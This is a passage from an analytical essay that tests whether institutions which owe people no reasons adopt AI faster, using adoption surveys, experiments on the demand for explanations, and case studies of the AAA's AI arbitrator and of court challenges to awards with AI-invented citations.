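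Including landlords weakens the claim further. US landlords generally don't have to tell rejected tenants why, though they must give notice if they relied on a credit or background report. This arguably makes them closer to platforms than to lenders, so if the claim were right, AI use should be higher in real estate than in finance. Both surveys found it was lower. If landlords rank second for institutional opacity, the rank correlation in the firm figures falls from 1 to 0.4. The original correlation is weak evidence because adding one sector changes it this much.

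The sectors are also poor stand-ins for the institutions that make the decisions. Professional services includes accountants, engineers and advertising agencies, and arbitrators are a tiny part of it. Most firms in the information sector do not moderate users' posts. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026), a Minneapolis Fed article, reports that educational services also rank near the top. That ranking is weak support for the claim, even though selective universities seldom explain their rejections, because teachers have many uses for chatbots that are unrelated to admissions.

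Finance fits neither category, because lenders must give reasons for refusing credit but can keep their scoring formulas private. A reader could therefore cite the 33.9 per cent as evidence for the claim by focusing on the private formulas, or against it by focusing on the required reasons.

The figures on speed, which is what the claim is about, look a little worse for it. In the year to September 2025, under the old wording, the share of finance firms using AI grew by 127 per cent, according to Allen, compared with 68 per cent for firms generally and a median of 76 per cent across five large industries. Growth in the information sector looks slow by comparison. The share of its workers using generative AI rose from 64.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 68.4 per cent in early 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, which draws on the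 same worker survey. Across all industries, the share rose from 33 per cent in August 2024 to 45 per cent in May 2026. But a sector that starts near the top has less room to grow, and the finance and information figures come from different surveys.

### Software, office work and firm size

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones they did and which of those they regularly used generative AI for. Computing jobs had some of the highest rates of AI use: 85.4 per cent of information security analysts, 81.2 per cent of computer programmers and 78.8 per cent of software developers.

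Programmers rarely have to turn people down, so freedom from explaining decisions is unlikely to be what attracts them to AI. They can run the code to see whether it works, which favours the rival explanation that AI spreads first where people can easily check its output. Easy checking doesn't fully explain adoption, because public relations specialists (80.4 per cent) and chief executives (79.7 per cent) use AI about as much as programmers and have no equivalent of a software test. However, both do a lot of writing, and drafts are quick to read and fix.

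A simpler explanation is that some industries have more office workers. Suppose, with invented but not outlandish numbers, that 75 per cent of office workers use AI and 10 per cent of everyone else does, whatever their employer owes the public. If s is the share of office workers in an industry, then

AI use = 10 + 65s per cent.

This reproduces the worker column of the table if office workers make up 92 per cent of staff in information, 82 per cent in finance, 80 per cent in professional services, 74 per cent in real estate, 58 per cent in wholesale trade and 17 per cent in hotels and restaurants. Those shares are guesses worked backwards from the table, and the share in finance is probably higher. But they are close enough to plausible that institutional opacity isn't needed to explain the ranking.

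Firm size can shift the ranking in the same direction, though how much depends on what the researcher counts. Willison calculates that by October 2026, AI use averaged 40.7 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3 per cent among those with one to four. Garcia Luna suggests that large firms have more repetitive work to automate, such as thousands of customer inquiries or invoices. Allen also mentions that a larger firm has more people and operations that might give it reason to answer yes.

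Fewer than 1 per cent of American firms have 250 or more employees, but those firms employ more than half of the workforce. Bonney and her co-authors found that weighting the Census answers by employment raises the national rate from 18 to 32 per cent. An industry dominated by big employers will therefore appear to use AI heavily in any survey of workers. Size makes little difference in a simple count of firms. Even if an industry had ten times the usual proportion of large firms, its rate would rise by only about 1.4 percentage points, far too little to explain the gap between information and retail. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* likewise found bigger differences between industries than between firm sizes. Office work therefore explains the firm ranking better than size does, though size also contributes in the worker survey.

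### Latitude and compliance

In some jobs, AI use differs from what researchers predicted. Exposure scores estimate how much generative AI could affect each occupation. Based on one such score, 61 per cent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants were expected to use AI, but only 16.8 per cent did, according to Equitable Growth's research summary *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The researchers cite privacy rules and the consequences of errors as obstacles in this sort of work. By contrast, 70.9 per cent of special education teachers and 49.0 per cent of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used AI, roughly double the predictions. The researchers think that workers with freedom in how they do their jobs often find uses not reflected in the scores.

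Rules seem to slow AI adoption and freedom seems to speed it up. Garcia Luna's explanation for low AI use in legal and compliance work, that professional liability makes firms cautious, is consistent with this. The pattern resembles the claim, but latitude over how to do a job is different from freedom to refuse people without explanation. A laundry worker, for example, has little power over anybody. Special education fits the claim even less well, because its teachers combine high AI use with some of the strongest duties to explain in American public life. US public schools must explain in writing why they refuse a service that parents ask for, and the parents can demand a hearing.

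Privacy is also a separate obstacle from the need to explain decisions. A hospital that keeps patient records out of a chatbot is protecting patients' data, and would have the same reason to do so even if it never had to explain a decision.

### What these surveys miss

The Bureau counts any use of AI, so a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as a firm whose software rejects ten thousand applicants. Uses like drafting emails appear to be much more common. Bonney et al. report that among firms using AI, 52 per cent used it in sales and marketing, 45 per cent in strategy and business development, and 41 per cent in IT. Writing and editing was the most common task for generative AI, at 85 per cent. The longer questionnaire covered 15 business functions, including human resources, but an employer could truthfully tick that box if it had only used AI to write a job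 advert.

Of the 18 per cent of firms that use AI, about 10 per cent told the Bureau that AI had performed tasks employees used to do. That is fewer than 2 per cent of all firms, and most of them reported only a small number of such tasks. Some of these tasks will have been decisions about people, but others will have been work such as proofreading. This rough calculation suggests that AI has taken over decisions from people at only a small share of the firms that use it.

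The surveys also miss some decision systems. The think tank EIG (2026) warns that workers may not realise that their specialised software contains AI, and a recruiter whose applicant database ranks CVs could easily say they don't use AI. The worker survey has a bigger gap, because it defines generative AI as technology that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. Staff at a bank that automated all its refusals with a scoring model would have no reason to mention it. These surveys therefore overstate the use of AI in decisions in some places and understate it in others, and the errors may well differ between institutions that explain their decisions and those that don't.

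A better survey would ask about the decision before the technology. The Bureau could ask whether, in the past year, a business used software to score, rank, approve or refuse people who wanted a job, a loan, insurance, a home or an account, or to take away something they already had. It should leave the word AI out of that question and ask separately what kind of software it was. For each type of decision, the firm would then report:

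- how many decisions it made, and what shares the software made alone or with human sign-off;
- the year it first used software for them;
- whether refused people got written reasons or could appeal before that year, and whether the law required it.

The last item has to refer to the time before adoption, because a government may impose a duty to explain in response to firms' automation. The year of first use would give the speed of adoption.

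The Bureau already has enough respondents to compare AI adoption between firms that must explain their decisions about people and firms that need not. If only one in twenty of the 117,000 firms made such decisions, the sample would still include almost 6,000 of them. Split evenly between the two groups and treated as a simple random sample, they would be enough to detect a difference in adoption of about 2.5 percentage points. Researchers could then compare firms of similar size that make similar numbers of decisions, so that office work and decision volume would not account for any difference. US insurance regulators have already asked insurers about AI in underwriting and claims, but a survey of one industry doesn't allow a comparison with industries that owe people less explanation.

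## Interviews and experiments on the demand for explanations

Yu, Talwalkar and their two co-authors used 16 interviews to find out why some people hold back from using AI, which counts of users do not show. They grouped the influences on professionals' choices into four factors: their own experience and biases, what they think of the model, what could happen to them if they use it, and what it could do to others, such as patients or employers.

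Seven of the 16 interviewees said that models give worse explanations than people do, which makes mistakes harder to find. One, a researcher in public health and welfare, said that people's mistakes can usually be explained, for instance by carelessness, but that when an algorithm gets something wrong, "it is harder to explain". This gives an institution a reason to avoid AI only if it expects to have to explain its mistakes.

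Clinicians also worried about liability and wanted to know whether the doctor, the hospital or the software company would be responsible for a bad recommendation. A medical researcher said that a doctor who pays for expensive malpractice insurance won't want an algorithm's instructions unless someone else takes on the liability. Judges may fear that a wrong decision will hurt them if they run for office. Some vendors now promise to compensate law firms for a chatbot's errors, but the lawyer is still responsible to the client.

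An interviewee with more than 20 years in law described how risk scores have changed criminal defence. Probation officers and other experts used to tell the court how likely a defendant was to reoffend, and the defence could cross-examine them. Now the defence gets a number instead, and the interviewee asked, "Well, what am I supposed to do with that score?"

The complaint is about losing a safeguard, the chance to cross-examine. A rejected job applicant never had that chance, so a score takes less away from her. This is probably the most intuitive case for the claim. But the courts in the lawyer's example adopted the score even though they have some of the best safeguards anywhere.

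Liability doesn't predict adoption very well in the interviews either. Lawyers use AI to sift documents, even though missing an important one could have serious legal consequences. Doctors, who also fear being sued, seldom use similar tools to review patient histories.

Sixteen interviews can show that a reason for avoiding AI exists and how it works, but not how common it is. Even in a random sample, seven out of 16 would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent. This sample was not random, because the researchers found people through collaborators, publications and referrals. Only two interviewees worked in law, and none of the four fields was recruitment, content moderation or arbitration, which is a bigger problem for the claim. If liability discourages people who face it from using AI, its absence should make AI easier to adopt elsewhere, but that is an inference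 about people who were not interviewed.

### Whether people demand more of machines

Philosophers dispute whether algorithms should have to explain more than people do, and experiments can test whether the public thinks they should. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) reports three experiments, each with about 200 Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. In each experiment, half the participants read about a human decider and half about an algorithm doing the same work. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far the decider should have to explain what information it used and how it weighed that information.

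| Decision | Demand on the human | Demand on the algorithm | Difference in standard deviations (d) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge assessing risk of reoffending | 5.17 | 5.79 | 0.59 |
| Recruiter screening video interviews | 4.73 | 5.66 | 0.73 |
| Radiologist reading scans | 5.43 | 5.77 | 0.36 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a d of 0.5 is a medium effect and a d of 0.8 is a large one, so there is a nontrivial double standard.

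People wanted about as much explanation from the algorithm in every setting. The amount they wanted from a human varied more and was lowest for the recruiter, who generally owes applicants no reasons. Replacing a recruiter with software therefore raised the demand for explanation more than replacing a judge did. The comparison is rough because separate samples read different stories. But if public demand for explanation slowed adoption, it would slow it most in hiring, which is the reverse of what the claim predicts. One could object that employers can ignore this demand.

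A further experiment suggests that people demand less explanation from human deciders because they wrongly believe they understand them better than algorithms. In it, 400 people rated how well they understood the way a judge or an algorithm assesses a prisoner who is up for parole, then wrote out the process step by step and rated their understanding again. Among those who had first read that such assessments are easy, the initial ratings were 4.64 for the judge and 3.96 for the algorithm. After the writing task, they fell to 3.26 and 3.23.

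The judge's advantage disappeared among people who had first read that the task is very difficult. In another experiment with 400 people, a radiologist's advantage also disappeared when participants first listed ways they differed from a radiologist. Bonezzi and his co-authors conclude that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another human does it the same way. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found a similar illusion about doctors in five experiments with 2,699 people.

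The illusion affects trust. When 300 people imagined failing a video screening, they rated their trust in a recruiter's decision at 4.05 out of 7 and in an algorithm's at 2.88. The feeling of understanding the recruiter accounted for a little over a third of that gap, although this part of the analysis is correlational. An institution that never explains its decisions may have relied partly on this unearned trust, and it loses some of it when it brings in an algorithm.

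### Trading explanation for accuracy

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in total. The studies tested how firmly people hold to their demand for explanations, but did not compare AI with human deciders. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating for the importance of being able to explain an AI's decision was 5 for parole, 3 for political news and 2 for organising photographs. Whether the AI decided or only recommended made no significant difference. In a later study, 261 people considered systems that were 60 to 90 per cent accurate, and at every level of accuracy they rated explanation well above "moderately important".

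Two of the studies asked people to choose between accuracy and explainability on a slider. One end stood for an AI that was completely accurate but could not be explained at all, and the other end for the reverse. Groups of 112 and 1,344 people both leaned towards accuracy. The lean was fairly small in both groups, about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint when calculated from the published test statistics. The instructions defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which the researchers admit may have made it sound more attractive.

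Cofone and Strandburg point out that the real trade-off between accuracy and explanation is often small. An institution that says it had to give up explanation for accuracy may therefore get public consent it hasn't earned. Nussberger and colleagues mention officials who blamed a "very complex algorithm" when administrators got Covid vaccines before frontline health workers. The algorithm was in fact a fairly simple formula that someone had written by hand.

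People may also be more willing to give up explanations in medicine than elsewhere. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two British citizens' juries, each of 18 people who deliberated for five days. The jurors favoured accuracy in the healthcare cases but gave explanation equal or greater weight in the others. Thirty-six people is a small sample, though they had far longer to think than study participants who answer by moving a slider.

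### Hearings, appeals and a human in the room

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, told people about a man called John who loses a case. Depending on the version, an arbitrator denies him a refund on a $2,500 camera, a court refuses him bail, or he gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decider had weighed the factors.

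People rated the algorithm as less fair than the human. A hearing raised the ratings of both, so an algorithm that gave a hearing could seem about as fair as a human who didn't. The researchers call this "algorithmic offsetting". An institution whose human process has few safeguards could therefore switch to AI without seeming less fair if it added a hearing or made decisions that people can follow, but this would also make it less opaque than before.

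An easier way to close the gap is to keep a human involved. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 people, again on sentencing, bail and arbitration, and added a human who reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision. This eliminated the fairness gap overall, even when the human barely looked at the case, though it closed the gap only partly among Black liberals, compared with completely among white and conservative participants. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token review makes a flawed system look legitimate. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) likewise found that people saw joint human–AI decisions much as they saw human ones.

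This is worrying for human sign-off, because if a glance reassures people as much as a proper review, an institution that answers only to public opinion has no reason to require more than a glance.

All of these people were judging decisions about somebody else. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers which of two hiring systems they would rather face, eight times each, with the features of both systems set at random. This shows how much each feature changes the chance that people choose a system:

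| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen, percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| Rejected applicants can get a human to look again | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits for bias | 6.8 |

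If the effects simply add up, people valued an explanation and an appeal together about as much as a human decision. They valued an appeal nearly the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10 or 30 per cent of good applicants. If they wanted appeals only to correct errors, that value should have risen with the error rate. They may see an appeal as a mark of respect, or they may doubt that it works in a system that makes so many mistakes, and the results are consistent with either.

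Job seekers also seemed to care little about what the human does. In one version, the AI made suggestions and a human decided. In another, the AI first screened people out and a human chose among the rest, so nobody looked at the applicants it had rejected. People preferred the first by only 3 points, which fits the human-washing result well.

Employers who use AI without safeguards may still find enough applicants, because people who need a job may apply anyway. The job seekers could not turn down both systems, and on a five-point scale they rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI (3.24) above the legitimacy of AI hiring (2.85).

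### What managers accept

The public's objections matter less for adoption than the views of those who buy the systems. *Do managers accept artificial intelligence?* (Gieselmann, Erdsiek and colleagues, 2025, Journal of Economic Psychology) reports four experiments with 2,025 people. According to Lau, in *Human Resources, Non-Human Decisions*, the participants were in Germany and the UK, all had management experience, and read short descriptions of AI tools. Three of the experiments compared human resources with finance, and the fourth compared it with marketing. Managers saw more risk in using AI in human resources and were less willing to invest in it there. Acceptance also fell when the AI carried out decisions with no prior human check.

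Managers were more reluctant to use AI on people than on budgets, which seems to count against the claim because employers explain very little to the applicants they reject. But finance in these experiments meant a department of a company, not a lender deciding who gets a loan. Human resources also deals with current employees, who can complain or sue more easily than applicants and can also resign. And the managers were stating preferences, which may differ from how companies recruit in practice.

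### An experiment that would test the claim

None of these experiments varies whether the institution used to give reasons, which is what the claim is about. *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) comes fairly close. It presented 4,250 people with three kinds of public decision and tested how different ways of giving reasons affect the perceived fairness of human and automated decisions. Reasons made decisions seem fairer, but they were reasons for the decision in front of the participant, and the claim depends on what people had already come to expect.

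Chen and colleagues cite earlier psychological research which found that denying people a say is especially aggravating when they expect to have one. If the same is true of reasons, people who have never been given reasons, and so don't expect them, should object less when a machine's decisions come without them.

A cheap experiment could check this. Participants would read about an office that had always given written reasons for its refusals, or one that never had. The office would then bring in either a new official or an AI system, and participants would rate how much that official or system should have to explain. Suppose they demand more explanation from the AI than from the official, by 0.6 standard deviations where the office used to give reasons and by 0.3 where it didn't. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the experiment would need about 350 people in each of the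 four groups, or 1,400 in all, fewer than Wang and colleagues recruited.

That would measure objections, and the claim is about adoption. To measure adoption, a very large employer or recruitment agency could pick half of its recruiting teams at random and have them send every rejected applicant the actual grounds for six months, while the other teams send the usual form letter. It would then offer every team the same screening software, and change the rule for half of each group:

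| First six months | After the software arrives |
|---|---|
| Written reasons | Written reasons |
| Written reasons | Form letter |
| Form letter | Written reasons |
| Form letter | Form letter |

The outcome would be the share of rejections that each team leaves to the software, with or without human sign-off. If the claim is right, that share should be highest in the last group and lowest in the first. The middle two groups would show whether the difference comes from the old habit or the current duty. Detecting a gap of half a standard deviation between any two groups would take about 63 teams per group, or roughly 250 in total.

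The software should not write the rejection letters, at least in the first trial. If it did, the teams that have to give reasons might adopt it fastest just to avoid writing the letters.

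## Arbitration compared with courts

In arbitration, the two sides of a legal dispute take it to a private arbitrator instead of a judge. They usually agree to this in a contract, long before any dispute arises, and the decision, called an award, binds them both. If the loser doesn't pay, a court will enforce the award. Businesses like arbitration because they can choose someone who knows their trade and keep the dispute from customers and competitors. Many consumers and employees go to arbitration only because they accepted standard terms that required it.

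Arbitrators generally owe the loser less explanation than judges do, so if institutions that explain less adopt AI sooner, arbitration should have adopted it before the courts did. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) now runs a system that drafts awards, but it started very slowly, and some judges were openly using AI well before the system existed.

### What an arbitrator owes the loser

Whether an award must include reasons depends on the contract and the rules the parties chose. The games company Valve has a customer agreement that calls for a written decision and a statement of reasons. The AAA's commercial rules don't require reasons by default, so two companies that use them may learn only who won and how much the loser owes. Either way, the public seldom sees the award unless someone takes it to court.

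Courts can do little about a bad arbitration award. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, a US court can set an award aside if a party got it by fraud or corruption, or if the arbitrator was clearly biased, refused to hear important evidence or otherwise misbehaved, or exceeded the powers given by the contract. A mistake about the facts or the law is not normally enough. David Horton, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), says that courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning. He doubts that a legal citation invented by AI would be enough on its own to set an award aside.

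AI use is harder to police in arbitration than in court. An appeal court can correct a legal error in a trial judge's ruling without knowing whether a person or an AI drafted it. The losing party in an arbitration usually can't challenge the decision for legal error. She has to challenge the procedure, which means showing that the arbitrator used AI and delegated too much to it, and she may have no way to find that out.

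### How the AI arbitrator works

The American Arbitration Association opened its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025 to two-party construction disputes argued entirely in documents. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) called it the first tool from a major arbitration institution to generate awards. The association trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards and on examples labelled by experts, according to its *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, helped build it.

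The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its product page, *AI Arbitrator*, describe the process:

1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The other side has 10 business days to accept the AI process. If it declines, the claimant gets a refund and any existing agreement to use the AAA leads to ordinary arbitration.
2. The claimant has 10 business days to send its arguments and evidence, the respondent has 10 to answer, and the claimant has 10 to reply. A counterclaim adds another round.
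3. The AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties check the summaries. It then writes an overview of the whole case with a timeline, and they can comment on that too.
4. The AI picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. If a party objects, for example because of bias, the AAA removes that arbitrator and the AI picks another.
5. The AI analyses the key issues for the arbitrator, who can give feedback, and then drafts an award "with brief reasoning".
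6. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it. The award is due within five business days of the parties' deadline for comments.

The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft. Once they have the award, they can ask the arbitrator to fix clerical, typographical and calculation errors, but not to reconsider the decision.

The association says that a human always decides the case, but under its rules both parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision". Both can be true if the arbitrator thinks the case through afresh, but an arbitrator who only reads the draft and finds nothing obviously wrong would also satisfy the rules.

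### Savings without a case count

The product page advertises cases that finish 20 to 25 per cent faster and cost 35 to 45 per cent less, and it attributes similar figures to "early results from the AI Arbitrator". The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* had given nearly the same numbers as the results of early testing in October 2025, three weeks before the launch. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the tool had issued no awards as of March 2026. The figures therefore began as test results, and live awards could not have confirmed them in the first four months.

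The AAA also told Bloomberg that the tool can shorten a case from 60 to 75 days to 30 to 45. That would be a saving of 40 to 50 per cent, about twice the advertised figure, but the parties would have to act faster than the rules require. If they take all the time the rules allow, even a case without a counterclaim lasts 45 business days, or nine weeks, plus the time for comments on the summaries.

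The American Arbitration Association (AAA) lists five prizes and a Webby nomination on the product page for its AI arbitrator, but not the number of cases the tool has decided. The page does show that the AAA has partly kept its promise to expand the tool in 2026. When Quinn Emanuel wrote about it in May, the tool handled only construction disputes. It now takes commercial disputes as well, but every case must still involve only two parties and be decided on documents alone. The AAA has also launched a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding prediction of how a dispute might end. *Introducing the AAA® AI Arbitrator* distinguishes the two tools on the grounds that only the arbitrator produces a binding award.

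Quinn Emanuel partly blames the slow start on the need for both sides to agree. Arbitration is closed to outsiders, but two companies with a construction dispute are customers, and either can refuse the AI. A rejected job applicant cannot refuse an employer's screening software. This is a serious problem for the claim that being free to withhold reasons speeds up adoption, because that freedom may do little if the people subject to the decisions can refuse the AI.

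The choice of construction disputes has a more ordinary explanation. Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025), by two partners at the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, describes these disputes as mostly small and fairly standardised, with familiar contracts and few hearings. It adds that the AAA's collection of documents-only awards is unusual and that similar collections for other kinds of dispute will be hard to find. Re and Solow-Niederman's account of codified justice would predict adoption where records are good and decisions are rule-like, and neither condition requires secrecy. But privacy gives the AAA an advantage, because competitors can't train on awards they haven't seen.

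### When the machine gives more reasons

In the American Arbitration Association's *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration’s Future*, Bridget McCormack, then the association's president, responds to the common complaint that AI is opaque. She argues that people accept decisions from judges and arbitrators whose reasoning they often can't see, while designers can build an AI system to show its reasoning.

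The AI's draft always contains some reasoning, and according to the American Arbitration Association (AAA) it cites the record. A human arbitrator under the ordinary commercial rules may provide no reasoning or citations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel thinks the process may be more transparent than a typical AAA arbitration, partly because the parties can correct a misunderstanding of their case before anyone decides it. Few human arbitrators show the parties a summary of how they understood the arguments.

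Still, the AI shows most of its work only to the arbitrator. The parties can check whether it understood their arguments, but not how it weighed them. The rules also require reasoning only in the draft. The arbitrator can rewrite any part of the draft, and the rules don't expressly require the signed award to include reasons, though it would be odd to cut them. Reasons that an AI drafted also may not be the real grounds for the decision.

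The AAA did not require reasons by default before it adopted its AI tool, and it may well explain more as a result, contrary to the expectation that AI leads institutions to explain less. Because the tool makes reasons so easy to produce, the amount of text a losing party receives will become a poor guide to how accountable the decision is.

### Arbitrators who may not say they use AI

An arbitrator can also open a chatbot. John LaPaglia, who buys PC games, brought an arbitration against Valve over its prices and a defective game. The arbitrator heard his case together with 22 others over ten days, and the hearing produced a 2,000-page transcript. The arbitrator issued a 29-page award for Valve 15 days after the last brief, a period that included Christmas.

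LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set the award aside. *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, by his lawyer, Morrow (2025), argued that the arbitrator had combined the cases without consent, refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share, and relied on AI to do his job. The evidence for the AI allegation was thin. The arbitrator had mentioned that he used ChatGPT to write an article for an aviation club and that he wanted to finish before a trip to the Galapagos. The award also contained facts from outside the record, including a remark that the gaming platform Roblox was doing well with horror elements. Morrow called this untrue on the grounds that Roblox is a children's game with no horror in it, but its users have made many horror games. A law clerk also asked ChatGPT whether AI wrote the Roblox passage, and its answer that AI probably had is very weak evidence.

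Valve replied that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's arbitration lawyer for submitting citations that AI had made up. It added that the petition itself included a quotation attributed to an 1853 case that does not contain it. *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator “Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence”* (2025), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, traced the words to an old printed note on the case, which a legal AI company's website had reproduced.

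In December 2025 the judge dismissed the petition because the dispute was worth less than the $75,000 required for federal jurisdiction. She did not decide whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether it would have mattered, so the allegation remains hard to assess.

In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled the arbitral award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* over its AI-generated reasoning. The arbitrator had dismissed a claim for about 1.2 million Canadian dollars because the claimants missed a 90-day deadline. Every legal authority in his award was fictitious, including three court decisions and a scholarly article. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), this is the first time a court is publicly known to have annulled an award on those grounds.

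The arbitrator told Global Arbitration Review that he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add legal authorities, which he did not check. If that is true, he had decided the case before the software supplied the legal support. The court nonetheless found that he had delegated his authority. This seems a stretch as a finding about who decided the case, because invented citations alone don't show who picked the winner. It makes more sense as a finding about what the parties were entitled to. As Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains, the court held that people who choose an arbitrator can expect that person to give them a reasoned decision. The court also said that it would not annul every award with false references, and that minor use of AI might do no harm.

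The parties caught the arbitrator only because he had cited authorities they could look up. If he had written only "the claim is out of time", nobody would have known. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect heavy reliance on AI without such glaring mistakes. As the tools invent fewer citations, this reliance will increasingly go undetected.

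Mayer Brown notes that, on the same facts, an English court would also ask whether the mistake caused "substantial injustice", so a challenge could fail if the claim would have failed because of the deadline anyway. French law allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, but Horton warns that the Federal Arbitration Act could override a categorical ban.

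### What arbitrators and their clients accept

In late 2024, researchers surveyed about 600 members of the National Academy of Arbitrators, who are mainly labour arbitrators, and got 219 replies. Cameron (2026), in *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated*, reports that 87 per cent of respondents said they did not use AI in their work as neutrals, which leaves about 28 people who did. An American Bar Association survey found that 27 per cent of lawyers used generative AI in 2024 and 31 per cent in 2025.

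The survey counts against the claim, with some caveats. The average Academy member is well over 70, and several respondents said they were too old or too close to retirement to bother with AI. Labour arbitrators also tend to write out their reasons, and one told Cameron that the parties had "bargained for those reasons, not for AI's". The survey therefore provides little evidence about arbitrators who give no reasons. Arbitrators who use AI may also not want to admit it. In Cameron's own straw poll of 15 arbitrators, one said he used it to summarise material and none admitted to drafting awards with it.

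Attitudes have probably shifted since. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. People who already trust AI are also more likely to use it, so this difference alone doesn't show that experience increases trust.

Respondents to a 2025 survey by Queen Mary University of London and the law firm White & Case were open to AI when it is explainable, disclosed and supervised, according to Law360. The organisers sought views from people who work with arbitration professionally, including company lawyers, arbitrators, private practitioners, academics and funders. A consumer whose only arbitration is about a faulty video game might have different preferences.

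Arbitral institutions in Stockholm, Vienna and China have issued AI guidelines, as has the American Arbitration Association. The association asks arbitrators to exercise independent judgment, verify AI output and tell the parties which tools they use. Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026) notes that some other institutions have no specific guidance. A duty to disclose helps honest arbitrators know what to do, but it is much less useful against someone who secretly uses a chatbot and deletes the history.

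### Whether courts got there first

Judges have used AI for years, sometimes openly. In January 2023 a Colombian judge asked ChatGPT about an autistic child's right to medical care without fees and put its answers in his ruling. The country's Constitutional Court later reviewed the case, found that the chatbot had not replaced his reasoning, and called for guidelines. China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI may assist judges but not decide for them. In June 2024 a court in Shenzhen introduced a language-model system that helps judges review files and draft judgments. The AAA introduced its tool more than a year later.

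Chinese courts are hard to use as a comparison. They must give reasons and hear appeals, but they are not independent of the Communist Party and have published far fewer judgments in recent years. Their caseload is a simpler explanation for their interest in AI. They receive more than 40 million cases a year, while the AAA says it has administered just over eight million since 1926.

American courts have been less systematic. The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) describes a review by Daniel Ho of Stanford and Helena Lyng-Olsen, who found courts using AI for administrative and judicial tasks, mostly without attracting attention. In 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors, and later told a senator that their staff had used AI. Courts can hide their use of AI too, but in those two cases the lawyers could read the reasons, the judges could replace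 the rulings, and the senator could demand an explanation.

Based on the known cases, courts appear to be ahead of arbitration in adopting AI. They would probably appear so even if arbitrators had started earlier, because court rulings are much easier to inspect. A lawyer can publicize a strange citation in a public judgment but may have a duty to keep quiet about one in a private award. The Academy survey, which doesn't depend on anyone getting caught, found low use.

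One comparison within arbitration favours the claim. The AAA, whose commercial rules are less strict about giving reasons than those of the main institutions in London, Paris and Singapore, was the first to launch an AI arbitrator. But the institution with the weakest duty to give reasons would be first of the four by chance a quarter of the time, and the AAA may also have been first because of its unusual store of similar cases. Overall, arbitration gives the claim little support, because the official system came late and was hardly used at first, and the extent of unofficial use is unknown.

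At least one legal AI vendor seems to consider courts worth pursuing as customers. In September 2026, Clio hired AAA president McCormack to lead its business with courts, according to Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion*.

### A signature that reveals very little

The AI arbitrator still carries risks, even though adoption is slow. Suppose its draft gets a clause in a building contract wrong and the human arbitrator signs it without noticing. The loser can't ask him to reconsider, and a court will rarely correct that kind of mistake. She doesn't have the draft, so she can't tell whether the mistake was the AI's or his. The rules also bar her from calling him to testify, and neither he nor the AAA is liable for the mistake, even though he signed the decision.

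The AAA says the arbitrator is responsible for finding and correcting deficiencies in the draft. But the $2,500 filing cost covers both the association's fees and the arbitrator's pay. Even the full $2,500 would pay for only five hours of work at an illustrative rate of $500 an hour. That may be enough to review a short file on an unpaid invoice, but probably not several hundred pages of site reports. An arbitrator who relies on the draft can finish sooner for the same pay.

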